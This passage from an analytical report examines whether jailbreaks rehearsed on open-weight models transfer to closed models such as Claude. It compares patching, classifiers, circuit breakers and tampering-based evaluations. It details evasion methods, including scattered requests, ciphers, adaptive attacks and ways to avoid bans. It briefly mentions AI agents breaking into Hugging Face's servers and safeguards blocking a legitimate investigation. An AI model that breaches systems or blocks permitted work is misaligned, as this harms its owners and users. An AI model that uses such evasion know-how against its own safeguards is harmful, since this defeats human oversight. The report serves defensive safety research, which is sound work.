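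Sitawarin and colleagues proposed that developers train their models against attacks that transfer from public models. They had in mind a provider that already makes direct attacks difficult, by keeping its weights secret to prevent white-box attacks and by using query limits and monitoring against attackers who develop their attacks by querying the target. Transfer attacks remain possible against such a provider. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) reasoned the same way in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. An attacker who has already prepared an attack needs only one attempt, which no rate limit will prevent.

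### How far secrecy helps

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured everything except the key. Claude Shannon later restated this as the assumption that the enemy knows the system. Engineers still follow the rule because designs leak, and replacing a stolen design is much harder than changing a key.

For closed models, the rule favours assuming a well-equipped attacker. Much about these products is already public, including how Anthropic trains its classifiers and, for Claude Fable 5, a long list of which cybersecurity requests they should block. But taken literally, the rule would have providers prepare for an attacker who has the model's own weights, and that can make a model much less accurate. In tests by Sitawarin and colleagues on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, an undefended model labelled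 80% of ordinary pictures correctly. The best model trained to resist white-box attackers, who have its weights, labelled 63% correctly, while one trained only against attacks from public models labelled 79% correctly. Nobody has made the same comparison for chatbots. If the pattern holds, preparing for attackers with surrogates would reduce a chatbot's performance far less than preparing for attackers who have stolen the model.

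Fenaux and colleagues concluded that a provider can also gain by concealing whether its model has a defence. They ran nine attacks on 181 image models, some of which had defences against altered pictures. Attackers did best when their surrogate matched the target in being defended or undefended. On ImageNet, using a defended surrogate against an undefended model reduced the damage by at least 25 percentage points on average. Using an undefended surrogate against a defended model could reduce it by as little as 2 points, although a matching surrogate sometimes did up to 3.7 times as much damage to a defended model.

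That advice has limited value for a company like Anthropic, because customers can see that a classifier exists. When Claude Fable's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, a different model answers it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company can still keep the classifier itself secret. No open release includes it, so an attacker who has rehearsed on even a very close copy of the model hasn't rehearsed on the classifier. He could practise against a public classifier such as Llama Guard instead, but it may miss different things. Imitating the real one would take many blocked messages, and he would lose the accounts he was trying to save.

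The classifier is also the part of a closed product most like a replaceable key. Anthropic reports that it can train a new one in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in another hour or two, though deployment may take days. Rebuilding the model takes far longer. But unlike a new key, which has nothing in common with the old one, a classifier retrained on mostly the same examples will probably keep many of its blind spots. A provider can reasonably count a secret classifier as protection against attacks rehearsed on surrogates, but not if the model behind it would comply with any attack the classifier missed.

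### Testing is cheap

The provider can download the same open models as the attacker. It can make jailbreaks on them, or collect ones others have made, and test them on its own product without risking a ban. Unlike an outsider, it can also switch off the classifiers to see which layer stopped each attempt. Rodríguez Béjar's team needed only 40 conversations per model to show that GPT-5 was much more vulnerable than Claude to jailbreaks from gpt-oss-120b. By comparison, Anthropic offers outside researchers up to $26,000 for one universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most dangerous questions in a field.

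Thousands of open models are available, but a provider may not need to test many. Sitawarin and colleagues collected 24 public models for each image dataset and found that training against three or four of them, chosen to represent different training methods, protected nearly as well as training against more. Providers of language models may need to choose differently, giving priority to models closely related to their own.

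The case for testing gets stronger if open and closed models are growing more alike, whether through distillation or because they learn from similar text. A provider's safeguards have to protect a product that will still be on sale when the next open models appear. Panfilov and colleagues similarly recommend that providers retest deployed models regularly. Their evidence concerns open models used to write attacks, and they argue that newly released models do this better.

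### Reasons to plan for a weaker attacker

Transfer to some frontier models is weak. Only 17.5% of the conversations rehearsed on gpt-oss-120b succeeded on Claude Opus 4.7, and the image attack by Cui's team did not help the attacker on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But if every attempt had a 17.5% chance, the attacker in the ban example would succeed after about six probes on average and keep his account. The rate may be far lower, though, on the requests that a provider guards most closely.

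A provider can point to tests of its whole system. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that more than 1,700 hours of attacks by hired or volunteer testers produced no jailbreak that answered all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. Testers can usually practise on open models at home. If some did, the result partly covers attackers with surrogates, but if none did, it is weak evidence about them. A provider could find out how much a surrogate helps by giving half its testers a close one and comparing the two groups.

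Earlier tests by Anthropic suggest that practicing on an open model without the classifier would leave much of an attacker's work undone. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an early version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four answered all eight, after an estimated average of 50 hours each. A program graded their answers as they went. Even people who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last one. An attacker could do some of that work offline, but the main difficulty seems to have been getting detailed answers past the classifier, and an open model gives no practice at that.

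Some providers have a more urgent problem than attackers who hold a similar model. *AI Security Leaderboard*, by the testing organisation FAR.AI, reports that combining known techniques at random produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that expert guidance raised these counts to 385 and 231. It reports that neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers do not need a surrogate to jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the developers of those models would gain more from fixing these weaknesses than from studying open models. The developers of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have less left to fix before surrogates become a leading concern.

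The strongest objection is that stricter safeguards block more of customers' harmless requests. Anthropic's classifiers have what it calls a safety margin, which means they block some requests that are probably harmless in case they aren't. In its 2026 account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic says that it made this margin wider than for earlier models and that the margin includes many uses it would rather allow. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide margin because of the model's cyber abilities and accepts that the classifiers will still block some harmless work. Retraining a classifier against new jailbreaks can also make it block more harmless requests. In one of Anthropic's 2025 tests, retraining raised the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions that the classifier blocked from 17.9% to 21.5%.

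Safeguards can be made less disruptive to customers. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing and calls the new safeguards equally robust. Both claims are Anthropic's own, and nobody else has confirmed the one about robustness. Sending blocked requests to a less capable model also reduces the disruption, because the customer still gets an answer.

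The objection applies to wider margins, not to tests. A provider can rehearse attacks on every major open release with little burden on anyone but its engineers, and then refuse more requests only if the jailbreaks transfer to its own model. The wider margin can also be temporary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider margin while the company works on false alarms. A provider could do the same when someone releases an open model closely related to its own, and narrow the margin again after retraining the classifier.

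### What providers say they assume

Anthropic's 2025 report on its Level 3 safeguards lists seven ways in which an attacker might get sustained help from Claude with a weapon:

1. He uses a universal jailbreak that is already public.
2. He finds a private one himself.
3. He gets a private one from someone else, for instance on the black market.
4. He abuses the exemption that Anthropic grants to vetted customers.
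5. He steals the model's weights.
6. He uses a copy that another thief has made available.
7. He learns what he needs through questions that look harmless.

None of the seven mentions practising on another model. Anthropic uses the word "transferable" for a technique that works across many questions, not across models. The company may still have considered surrogates, since this version is redacted and a companion document, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), explains that Anthropic withholds details of its threat models so as not to encourage attempts.

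An attacker with a surrogate model would fit under the second item. Anthropic considers that route unlikely because the attacker would have to find the jailbreak well before bug bounty researchers, its hired testers and the people who post jailbreaks online. Once Anthropic learns of a technique, it can retrain the classifier. A good surrogate would speed up the attacker's search without triggering Anthropic's monitoring. It would also speed up the bounty researchers' search, since they can download the same model, so it's unclear which side gains. Anthropic's argument is weakest when the surrogate is a private distilled copy, which only the attacker would have.

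The fifth item, theft of the weights, is the closest Anthropic's list comes to covering an attacker with a private copy of Claude. Anthropic relies on its security controls to prevent such theft. Those controls don't address a model distilled from Claude's answers, which would be a poorer copy but much easier to get. Anthropic published the list in May 2025, more than a year before US agencies accused Chinese companies of copying Claude on a large scale.

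Anthropic also said when it announced the Level 3 safeguards that they don't aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks. Rodríguez Béjar's team wrote a separate conversation for each request in its transfer experiments, so its jailbreaks would mostly fall outside the safeguards' stated scope. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic kept its focus on publicly known universal jailbreaks and grouped the remaining dangers under "other threat variants".

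Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in 2026, doesn't mention rehearsal either, but rehearsal would clearly fit under discoverability, one of its four measures, which rates how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak scores highest, and one that takes months of specialist work scores zero. An open-weight model similar to the target could cut those months to days, so the same jailbreak would deserve a higher score after that model's release. Another of the four measures already takes into account what other tools can do at the time. On that measure, a jailbreak that lets a model find a famous software flaw scores high if no other tool could find the flaw at the time, and zero once every scanner can.

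*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach, which combines security for the weights with safeguards in training and deployment. It starts by identifying what a dangerous model could do, who might misuse it and how. Someone with a similar open model could be one of those people. OpenAI's commitment to layered safeguards doesn't specify which of the three attackers the company has in mind.

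### What evaluators ask for

*Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarizes the UK AI Security Institute's advice on judging safeguards against misuse. It recommends that a developer state what its safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is enough. The institute also thinks it is valuable for developers to name the attackers they have considered and any assumptions they make. The summary doesn't mention surrogates or open models, so a developer could follow all five steps without considering either.

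*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) builds on the same steps for AI assistants that customers access through an API. A safety case is a structured argument that risk stays below a stated level. A developer who bases this argument on how many hours testers needed to break its product assumes that real attackers will have no better tools. If attackers have a surrogate model and the testers did not, the argument could underestimate the risk.

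FAR.AI's minimum standard for safeguards leaves out methods that repeatedly revise an attack using the target model's replies or internals. FAR.AI has put these off to later versions because they are often more complex and expensive. Its tests therefore cover known techniques in many combinations, but not a jailbreak that someone has refined for weeks on a private copy. A model can pass and still be vulnerable to such a jailbreak, and FAR.AI warns that passing doesn't make a model secure.

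The academic paper *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) takes as its main threat an attacker who has a weaker open model stripped of its safeguards and access to a stronger closed one. This attacker uses the open model as a second source of help rather than a practice target, but the same assumption about what attackers have would suit both uses.

Anthropic's own standard arguably already requires safeguards designed for attackers who hold a similar model. Its Level 3 rules require tests showing that attackers "with realistic access levels and resources" are highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help, and a model that anyone can download for free is a realistic resource. The 2025 report also lists developments that should prompt Anthropic to review its safeguards, such as new public jailbreaks or a change in the number of likely attackers, but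 the release of an open model that closely resembles Claude isn't on the list. If a listed development seriously weakens its case, Anthropic promises to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

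## Fixing single jailbreaks or defending against whole classes of attack

When a provider finds that jailbreaks rehearsed on an open model work on its closed one, it can patch the closed model by blocking those jailbreaks and close variants. It can also harden the product with a defence meant to stop a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has tried yet. Providers generally do both, so they have to decide how much to spend on each.

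### How a patch works

A provider usually patches in four steps:

1. Detect the jailbreak, through monitoring, a bug bounty or a post on social media.
2. Collect examples of prompts that worked.
3. Generate variants, by having a language model write many prompts that use the same trick for different harmful requests.
4. Retrain a safety classifier on the variants, mixed with harmless prompts so that it doesn't start blocking those, or write a filter that matches them.

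The third step is meant to make the fix cover a jailbreak's underlying technique, not just its wording. Rehearsal on an open model interferes most with the first step, because the provider can't collect a jailbreak until someone uses it on the product or reports it.

### Rapid Response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued for patching in *Rapid Response*. Researchers had made little progress in a decade of trying to make image-recognition models robust, and attackers had broken even strong defences for language models within hours of release. Peng and colleagues therefore measured how well a provider could do by reacting quickly.

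The team tested defences against six known kinds of jailbreak, including ciphers and conversations that lead gradually up to a harmful request. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind Llama Guard 2, a public classifier that screened the prompts. For each kind of jailbreak, the defence got as few as one successful example, and a language model wrote 1,000 imitations. The team compared five ways of using this material, from text-matching rules to retraining the classifier.

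Retraining the classifier worked best, cutting the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as those using a cipher the classifier hadn't seen. Text-matching rules also did well on the same kinds of attack, but their effectiveness fell much more on altered versions. Without imitations of the attacks to train on, the retrained classifier let through about 12% of attacks, compared with 1.3% when it trained on all 1,000 imitations of each kind.

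Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. Peng and colleagues suspect this somewhat understates the increase, because the classifier had just been trained on prompts from the same collection that they used to measure refusals.

The bigger limitation is that the team chose the altered versions in advance. Nobody studied the patched classifier to find a way round it, as a real attacker would. The experiment also assumed that the provider could recognise a harmful answer soon after sending it.

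### Patching since 2024

Later work has mostly tried to automate the cycle. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a detector on one month of human-labelled prompts and found that it got worse over the next nine months. Retraining it regularly on its own labels kept it up to date without more human labels, because jailbreaks changed slowly. This suggests that patching can keep pace with ordinary traffic. An attacker who prepares a new jailbreak offline is a harder case, because a detector that misses it will label it harmless and then train on that mistake.

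Classifiers can also adapt quickly to a known attack. The one in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two training updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a classifier that screens live traffic for a real product. When a new jailbreak or an unfamiliar kind of harmful request gets past it, the system writes matched harmful and harmless examples and retrains the classifier on them. The experiments cover six rounds of this process.

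*GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, instead of waiting for an attack. That should help against published jailbreaks, but not against one an attacker found on a private copy of an open model and kept secret.

The best-documented patch to a commercial model is the one for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The company then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it doesn't say how long this took.

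The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already found the model too restrictive. The classifier added little security, since every model that Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. But Anthropic had another reason to act, because it was trying to get its product back on sale.

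### Training the model to resist

One way to harden a model is adversarial training. The developer attacks its own model, adds the successful attacks to the training data with refusals as the correct answers, and trains again. The ideal version looks for the weights *w* that solve

min<sub>*w*</sub> average<sub>*x*</sub> max<sub>*a* ∈ *A*</sub> *L*(*w*, *a*(*x*))

Here *x* is a request, *a* is an attack from the set *A* that disguises the request, and *L* measures how badly the model behaves. The inner "max" finds the worst attack on the current weights, and the outer "min" adjusts the weights to withstand it. Because the worst attack changes whenever the weights do, the developer has to keep searching throughout training. This takes a lot of compute for language models, because automated searches such as the 2023 suffix attack are slow.

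An alternative that takes less compute is to train on a fixed set of attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) say in *The Attacker Moves Second* that experience with image models shows this fails against new attacks. Those models became robust only when developers searched for new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack in *A*. A developer who trains against gibberish suffixes shouldn't expect protection from role-play attacks.

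Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, act on the model's internal representations. Jailbreaks vary widely, but the harmful answers they produce may pass through similar internal states. The developer trains the model so that these states no longer lead to a usable answer. In principle this stops new attacks too, because the defence doesn't depend on recognising the prompt.

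Circuit breakers haven't held up against determined attackers. Nasr's team trained a program to write jailbreaks against a model that used them, and the program's jailbreaks succeeded on 100% of requests from HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests.

### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic has put most of its published effort into classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach. Anthropic starts with a constitution, a written set of rules that lists permitted and forbidden content. In the chemical weapons example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers of both kinds. Anthropic then translates and rewords them, disguises some with known jailbreak techniques, and trains one classifier to read prompts and another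 to read answers. The second classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

This counts as hardening because the classifiers are trained to recognize dangerous content regardless of which jailbreak produced it. Anthropic can cover a new danger by rewriting the rules and generating new examples.

The team invited 405 people to try to make a prototype answer ten questions about weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had obtained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. The prototype couldn't be sold, though, because it refused far too many harmless requests. A refined version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts it hadn't trained on, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more compute. Anthropic has since said its bug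 bounty found one universal jailbreak.

For the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic first looked for ways past the old design. Testers got through by scattering a request across harmless-looking material, or by having the model answer in a code that made no sense without the question. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker who needs the closed model's full ability therefore loses some of it, although the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could reduce the loss.

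Anthropic's remedy was a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. It took 50% more compute to run, so the company added a lightweight first check, which it later replaced with a linear probe. The probe is a small calculation on internal representations that the protected model already produces, so it adds almost no compute. Only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to the full classifier. The table gives the figures for each stage from *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

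| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then full one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe first, then full one | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

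The savings in computing are large and convincing, but the gains in security are less certain because testers found so few jailbreaks and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced three or four jailbreaks, so finding one is encouraging but could be luck. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

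The probe and the full classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two full classifiers do. This brings the layers closer to failing independently, and if they did, the chance of an attack getting past both would be the product of their miss rates. The probe also reads the closed model's internals, which customers can't see. An attacker with a good distilled copy could train a similar probe on the copy and practise against that, but it is unknown whether that probe would resemble the real one closely enough for the practice to help.

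A refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals for every 10 million requests. Rates can be far higher for a product with a wide safety margin. When Fable 5 came out, asking "What is protein?" got a user switched to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic has since adjusted the biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests.

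### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence can look strong only because nobody tried hard to beat it. Nasr's team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The team let its attackers study each design and use a lot of computing power. It used three kinds of automated search and a public contest with over 500 participants.

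Attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one that had been trained on a fixed set of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks got past three of four stand-alone classifiers more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. On a subset of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. Some of these defences target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, but the results for jailbreaks were similar.

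*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports the same pattern. An attack that learns as it goes succeeded 98% of the time on an unprotected system and 97.9% of the time when Llama Guard 3 protected it. A newer defence that looks up safety rules from a stored collection reduced the success rate only to 93.4%. Llama Guard 3 had done better against Lin's attack, which didn't adapt to it.

Nasr's attackers had advantages that a customer of a closed product lacks. They worked directly on the defended system, and when they attacked classifiers, their search used the classifier's confidence score after each try. Someone who rehearses on an open model gets no such score from the closed product and loses accounts when his attempts on it fail. The results show that the defences' original tests were much too easy, but they don't show how often a jailbreak made on a surrogate would beat the same defences at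 the first attempt. Anthropic's classifiers weren't among the 12 defences tested.

Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. They recommend testing a system with human attackers who are given the details of all its defences.

### Screening prompts with small models

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Hongyu Cai and colleagues, May 2026) presents a defence that uses transfer to catch jailbreaks. If a jailbreak made for a large model often works on small ones too, a provider can first try each prompt on a tiny model and see how it responds.

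The system sends the prompt to a model with as few as 125 million parameters, which writes 20 draft answers. Llama Guard 2 checks each draft, and if it judges more than three unsafe, the system blocks the prompt before it reaches the large model. The drafts can be clumsy because no user sees them. The jailbreak also doesn't have to work on every draft to be caught, since harmless prompts almost never produced an unsafe one and even a few are a warning sign.

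The team tested the defence with jailbreaks made for three open models. On average, it reduced the share that got through by 32% compared with having Llama Guard 2 read the prompt alone. The reduction was 57% for gibberish suffixes but only about 8% for AutoDAN, an attack that writes more natural prompts. The defence therefore helped least against prompts in ordinary language, the kind that has transferred best to closed models.

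Screening reduced the share of attacks that got through by a further 17% on average compared with checking the large model's answer afterward, again with large variation. It was also much faster, taking 0.4 to 1.4 seconds per blocked attack, while checking full answers took up to 334 seconds on one of the large models.

Both approaches refused 2% of harmless prompts, and the tests used everyday prompts rather than questions from chemists or security engineers. Anthropic reports a rate of 0.05% on real traffic. The two figures come from different tests, but a provider would probably need to close much of that gap before using the screen on its own.

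An attacker can also download the small models, so he could check every jailbreak against them and keep only those that produce harmless drafts. Cai and colleagues think this would be difficult, because small and large models divide text into tokens differently. The provider could also keep secret which small models it uses and change them from time to time. A harder problem may be prompts that the small model can't follow, such as ciphers, which transferred poorly in Angell's experiments. A large model might decode a cipher while the small model writes harmless nonsense.

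### Comparing the two investments

Suppose that an attacker with a surrogate makes a new variant of his jailbreak every hour and tries each one once on the closed model. A share *p* of the variants transfer. The provider spots each working jailbreak as soon as he uses it and blocks it *F* hours later, but the fix stops only that variant. At any moment he has a working jailbreak if at least one variant from the last *F* hours transferred, and the chance of that is

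1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*F*</sup>

If 20% of variants transfer and a fix takes a day, this comes to more than 99%, so patching never catches up. The table uses the same invented attacker with lower transfer rates, a faster fix, and the earlier example's ban after 20 failures.

| Variants that transfer | Average probes per success | Chance of success before a ban | Time with a working jailbreak, one-day fix | Time with a working jailbreak, four-hour fix |
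|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 99% | Over 99% | 59% |
| 5% | 20 | 64% | 71% | 19% |
| 1% | 100 | 18% | 21% | 4% |

A defence that cuts the transfer rate from 20% to 1% raises the average number of probes needed for a success from 5 to 100, well past the point where the account is banned. The attacker can still succeed, but he needs about five accounts each time, and the provider can study his failed attempts. Speeding up fixes without cutting transfer helps much less, because he still has a working jailbreak more than half the time.

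Hardening also makes patching more manageable. With 24 variants a day and 20% transfer, the provider has nearly five new jailbreaks to fix every day. At 1% transfer, it has one about every four days.

A good patch can narrow the difference. If retraining on generated variants blocks 93.6% of altered versions, as it did in Peng's experiment, a 20% transfer rate for that kind of jailbreak falls to about 1.3%, nearly as low as the hardened product's. The attacker then has to find a new kind of jailbreak rather than a new variant. The comparison therefore depends on how long that takes, which nobody has measured for people who rehearse on open models. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the patched classifier, but Nasr's results suggest that a determined one would.

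The drop from 20% to 1% is also an assumption. None of these studies measured how much a defence reduces transfer from an open model to a closed one. The nearest figure is for the 2025 classifiers, which cut the share of attempts that the system didn't refuse from 86% to under 5%. That is a similar proportional reduction, but it comes from automated tests rather than from people using surrogate models.

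Hardening costs more at the start. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A provider also pays to run classifiers on every request, though newer designs have made this a small expense. Each patch costs less, but the expense adds up. Extra refusals also add up if every retraining makes the classifier a little more cautious.

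### When patching is the better use of money

Patching makes the most sense against people who copy jailbreaks they find online and can't alter them. A provider that blocks a popular public jailbreak within a day stops most of these users with little effort, even if a skilled attacker could quickly produce variants.

Peng and colleagues say that rapid response is also likely to work better when no single failure does much damage, because the provider can fix the flaw before the harm accumulates. That is the case for a weapons project that needs weeks of help. A single working exploit can do serious damage by itself, so money for cybersecurity is better spent on hardening. Peng and colleagues add that providers may get a warning if people test a jailbreak on something trivial, such as a swear word, before using it for anything serious. An attacker with a surrogate can run those tests privately,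 so the provider doesn't get that warning.

A provider that already has strong classifiers gets more from each patch, as the bottom row of the table shows. Small companies may have little choice but to patch, since they can afford to retrain a public classifier on recent attacks but not to run a research programme like Anthropic's.

Some jailbreaks aren't worth fixing. On the draft severity scale that Anthropic published after the Fable 5 episode, a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. By that standard, the Amazon finding hardly justified a patch that made the product worse for programmers. The scale also lets Anthropic raise the rating of a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental ability of the model and would take a long time to patch. Against such flaws, the provider has to rely on defences it built beforehand.

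## What open models give to those who build defences

Much of the research on defences described so far used open models. Peng's team tested patching partly on two small ones, and Cai's team used even smaller ones to screen prompts. Supporters of open release argue that such work makes all models safer, including closed ones, and that developers should count this benefit when deciding whether to publish weights.

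### The July 2026 letter

The best-known version of the argument is an open letter dated 24 July 2026. CBS News reported that more than 70 companies had signed it, and the number of signatories had passed 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which hosts the letter. Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, joined within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. In *Open letters about AI development*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to head off US limits on open models.

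The signatories accept that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. They also argue that openness may be one of the most important routes to safe AI, because it lets many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They cite no studies or figures.

The letter makes two claims about defence that are easy to confuse. One is that people who defend computer systems need strong models of their own. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack, so it used open models instead. That is a real benefit, but it is unrelated to stopping jailbreaks.

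The other claim is that open weights help people build safeguards, because outsiders can study why attacks work and build defences in public, where others can try to break them. They can repeat each other's experiments on exactly the same model, whereas a closed provider may change or retire its model at any time. They can also develop jailbreak tests on open models and then use them on closed ones.

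### Jailbreak tests made on open models

Fixed lists of jailbreaks become less useful as tests when developers train on them. Automated attacks write different prompts for each model, which makes comparisons between models unfair. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University, describes a test meant to avoid both problems, which researchers can regenerate when it becomes outdated.

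The team used published attack methods to make a large pool of jailbreaks on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It kept 500, favouring those that worked on the most models, and tried them on ten models that were not used to make them. The table compares several ways of choosing the prompts. The last column gives the share of model pairs that the test could separate with confidence.

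| Test | Average success on the ten models | Model pairs it told apart |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 18% | 76% |
| WildJailbreaks, an existing collection | 63% | 87% |
| Random choice from the team's pool | 53% | 87% |
| Prompts that worked on the most open models | 82% | 71% |
| Best prompts for each request | 73% | 84% |

The most successful test was not the best at comparing models, because a prompt that jailbreaks nearly every model can't show which is safer. Although the average was 82%, a version of Llama 3 trained with circuit breakers complied with only 7% of the prompts, so the other nine models must have averaged about 90%.

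In a wider trial without the circuit-breaker model, all 13 models complied with more than 60% of the prompts. *Jailbreak Distillation* lists two closed models among them, GPT-4o and o1. Both are now old, and nobody has published the same test on a 2026 closed model.

When the team built a new test without any of the original prompts, only 4 of the 45 pairs of models changed order in the ranking. Dropping the two Llama models from the four used to make the test barely affected a larger Llama model, whose jailbreak rate went from 93.8% to 93.6%. Prompts that work on several unrelated models can apparently jailbreak a target without being developed on a related model, but this target was easy to jailbreak, and the result might differ for a well-defended one.

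A closed provider could run this kind of test with little compute, because the compute-intensive search for jailbreaks happens only once. But the test is itself a set of working jailbreaks, and an attacker could make a similar set with the same free models. The team considered the ethical risk small because it used only attack methods that were already public. Still, its results on GPT-4o and o1 are evidence that attacks rehearsed on open models can work on closed ones, as well as that open models help testers.

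A low score on the test doesn't show that a model is secure. Circuit breakers did well against these fixed prompts but failed completely against the adaptive attack by Nasr's team. The test also doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues say their method can't replace people who search for new attacks. Drawing on experience with its own classifiers, Anthropic warns in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may fit their defences to a narrow set of cases.

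### Stricter tests through tampering

A test that uses only prompts can miss a dangerous ability if nobody has found a prompt that reveals it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest that testers also alter a model's weights or internal activations, which may bring out abilities that no known prompt reaches. They compare this to the way engineers design buildings to bear several times the expected load.

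To test this, they applied eight methods of unlearning to Llama 3 8B. Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. Saved copies from different stages of training and one model from earlier work brought the total to 65 models. They attacked each one with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, including brief retraining, then measured how much of the knowledge came back using a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

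The original model scored 70%. The best version from each method scored 24–32%, so most of the knowledge seemed to be gone. The strongest prompt attacks raised the scores to only 27–39%, but tampering raised them to 57–71% for seven of the eight methods. The eighth stayed at 36%, but that model could no longer write fluently. Someone who had tried only prompts would have wrongly concluded that most of these methods worked.

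The tampering also took little retraining, at most 128 examples and 16 steps. A single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The better of two retraining attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

Those prompt attacks were already public, so the team's members from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) added a private one that the colleagues who built the defences couldn't see. Retraining matched or beat this private attack on 60 of the 65 models. A closed provider could therefore use tampering to get a cautious estimate of what an unfamiliar jailbreak might achieve, including one that an attacker has rehearsed in private.

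In the same data, Che and colleagues found that three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks did. Attacks that look different may therefore exploit related weaknesses, so results from a few could help predict the others. Adding tampering results to prompt results raised the correlation between models' forecast and actual worst cases from 0.77 to 0.83.

These results come from one small model. The team also attacked nine versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained, including eight trained to refuse harmful requests. Retraining again tended to work better than prompting, but nine models were too few to show whether success with one method predicted success with the other. Tampering may also overstate the danger for a closed product, because customers normally can't change the weights. A provider could treat the result as a rough upper limit but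 shouldn't report it as the likely success rate of a jailbreak.

### Defences broken in public

Circuit breakers are a good example of what openness adds. Anyone can download a Llama 3 model that uses them, so Zhang's team and Che's team each tested it without needing permission. If a closed provider had invented circuit breakers and published only its own results, outsiders would have had much less chance to check those results.

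Public research has so far been better at showing which defences fail than at producing ones that last. None of the eight unlearning methods kept the knowledge out while leaving the model useful. Che and colleagues released 64 of their models so that others could look for something better. Even the failures can help a closed provider avoid spending money on a defence that outsiders have already broken.

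### From research to products

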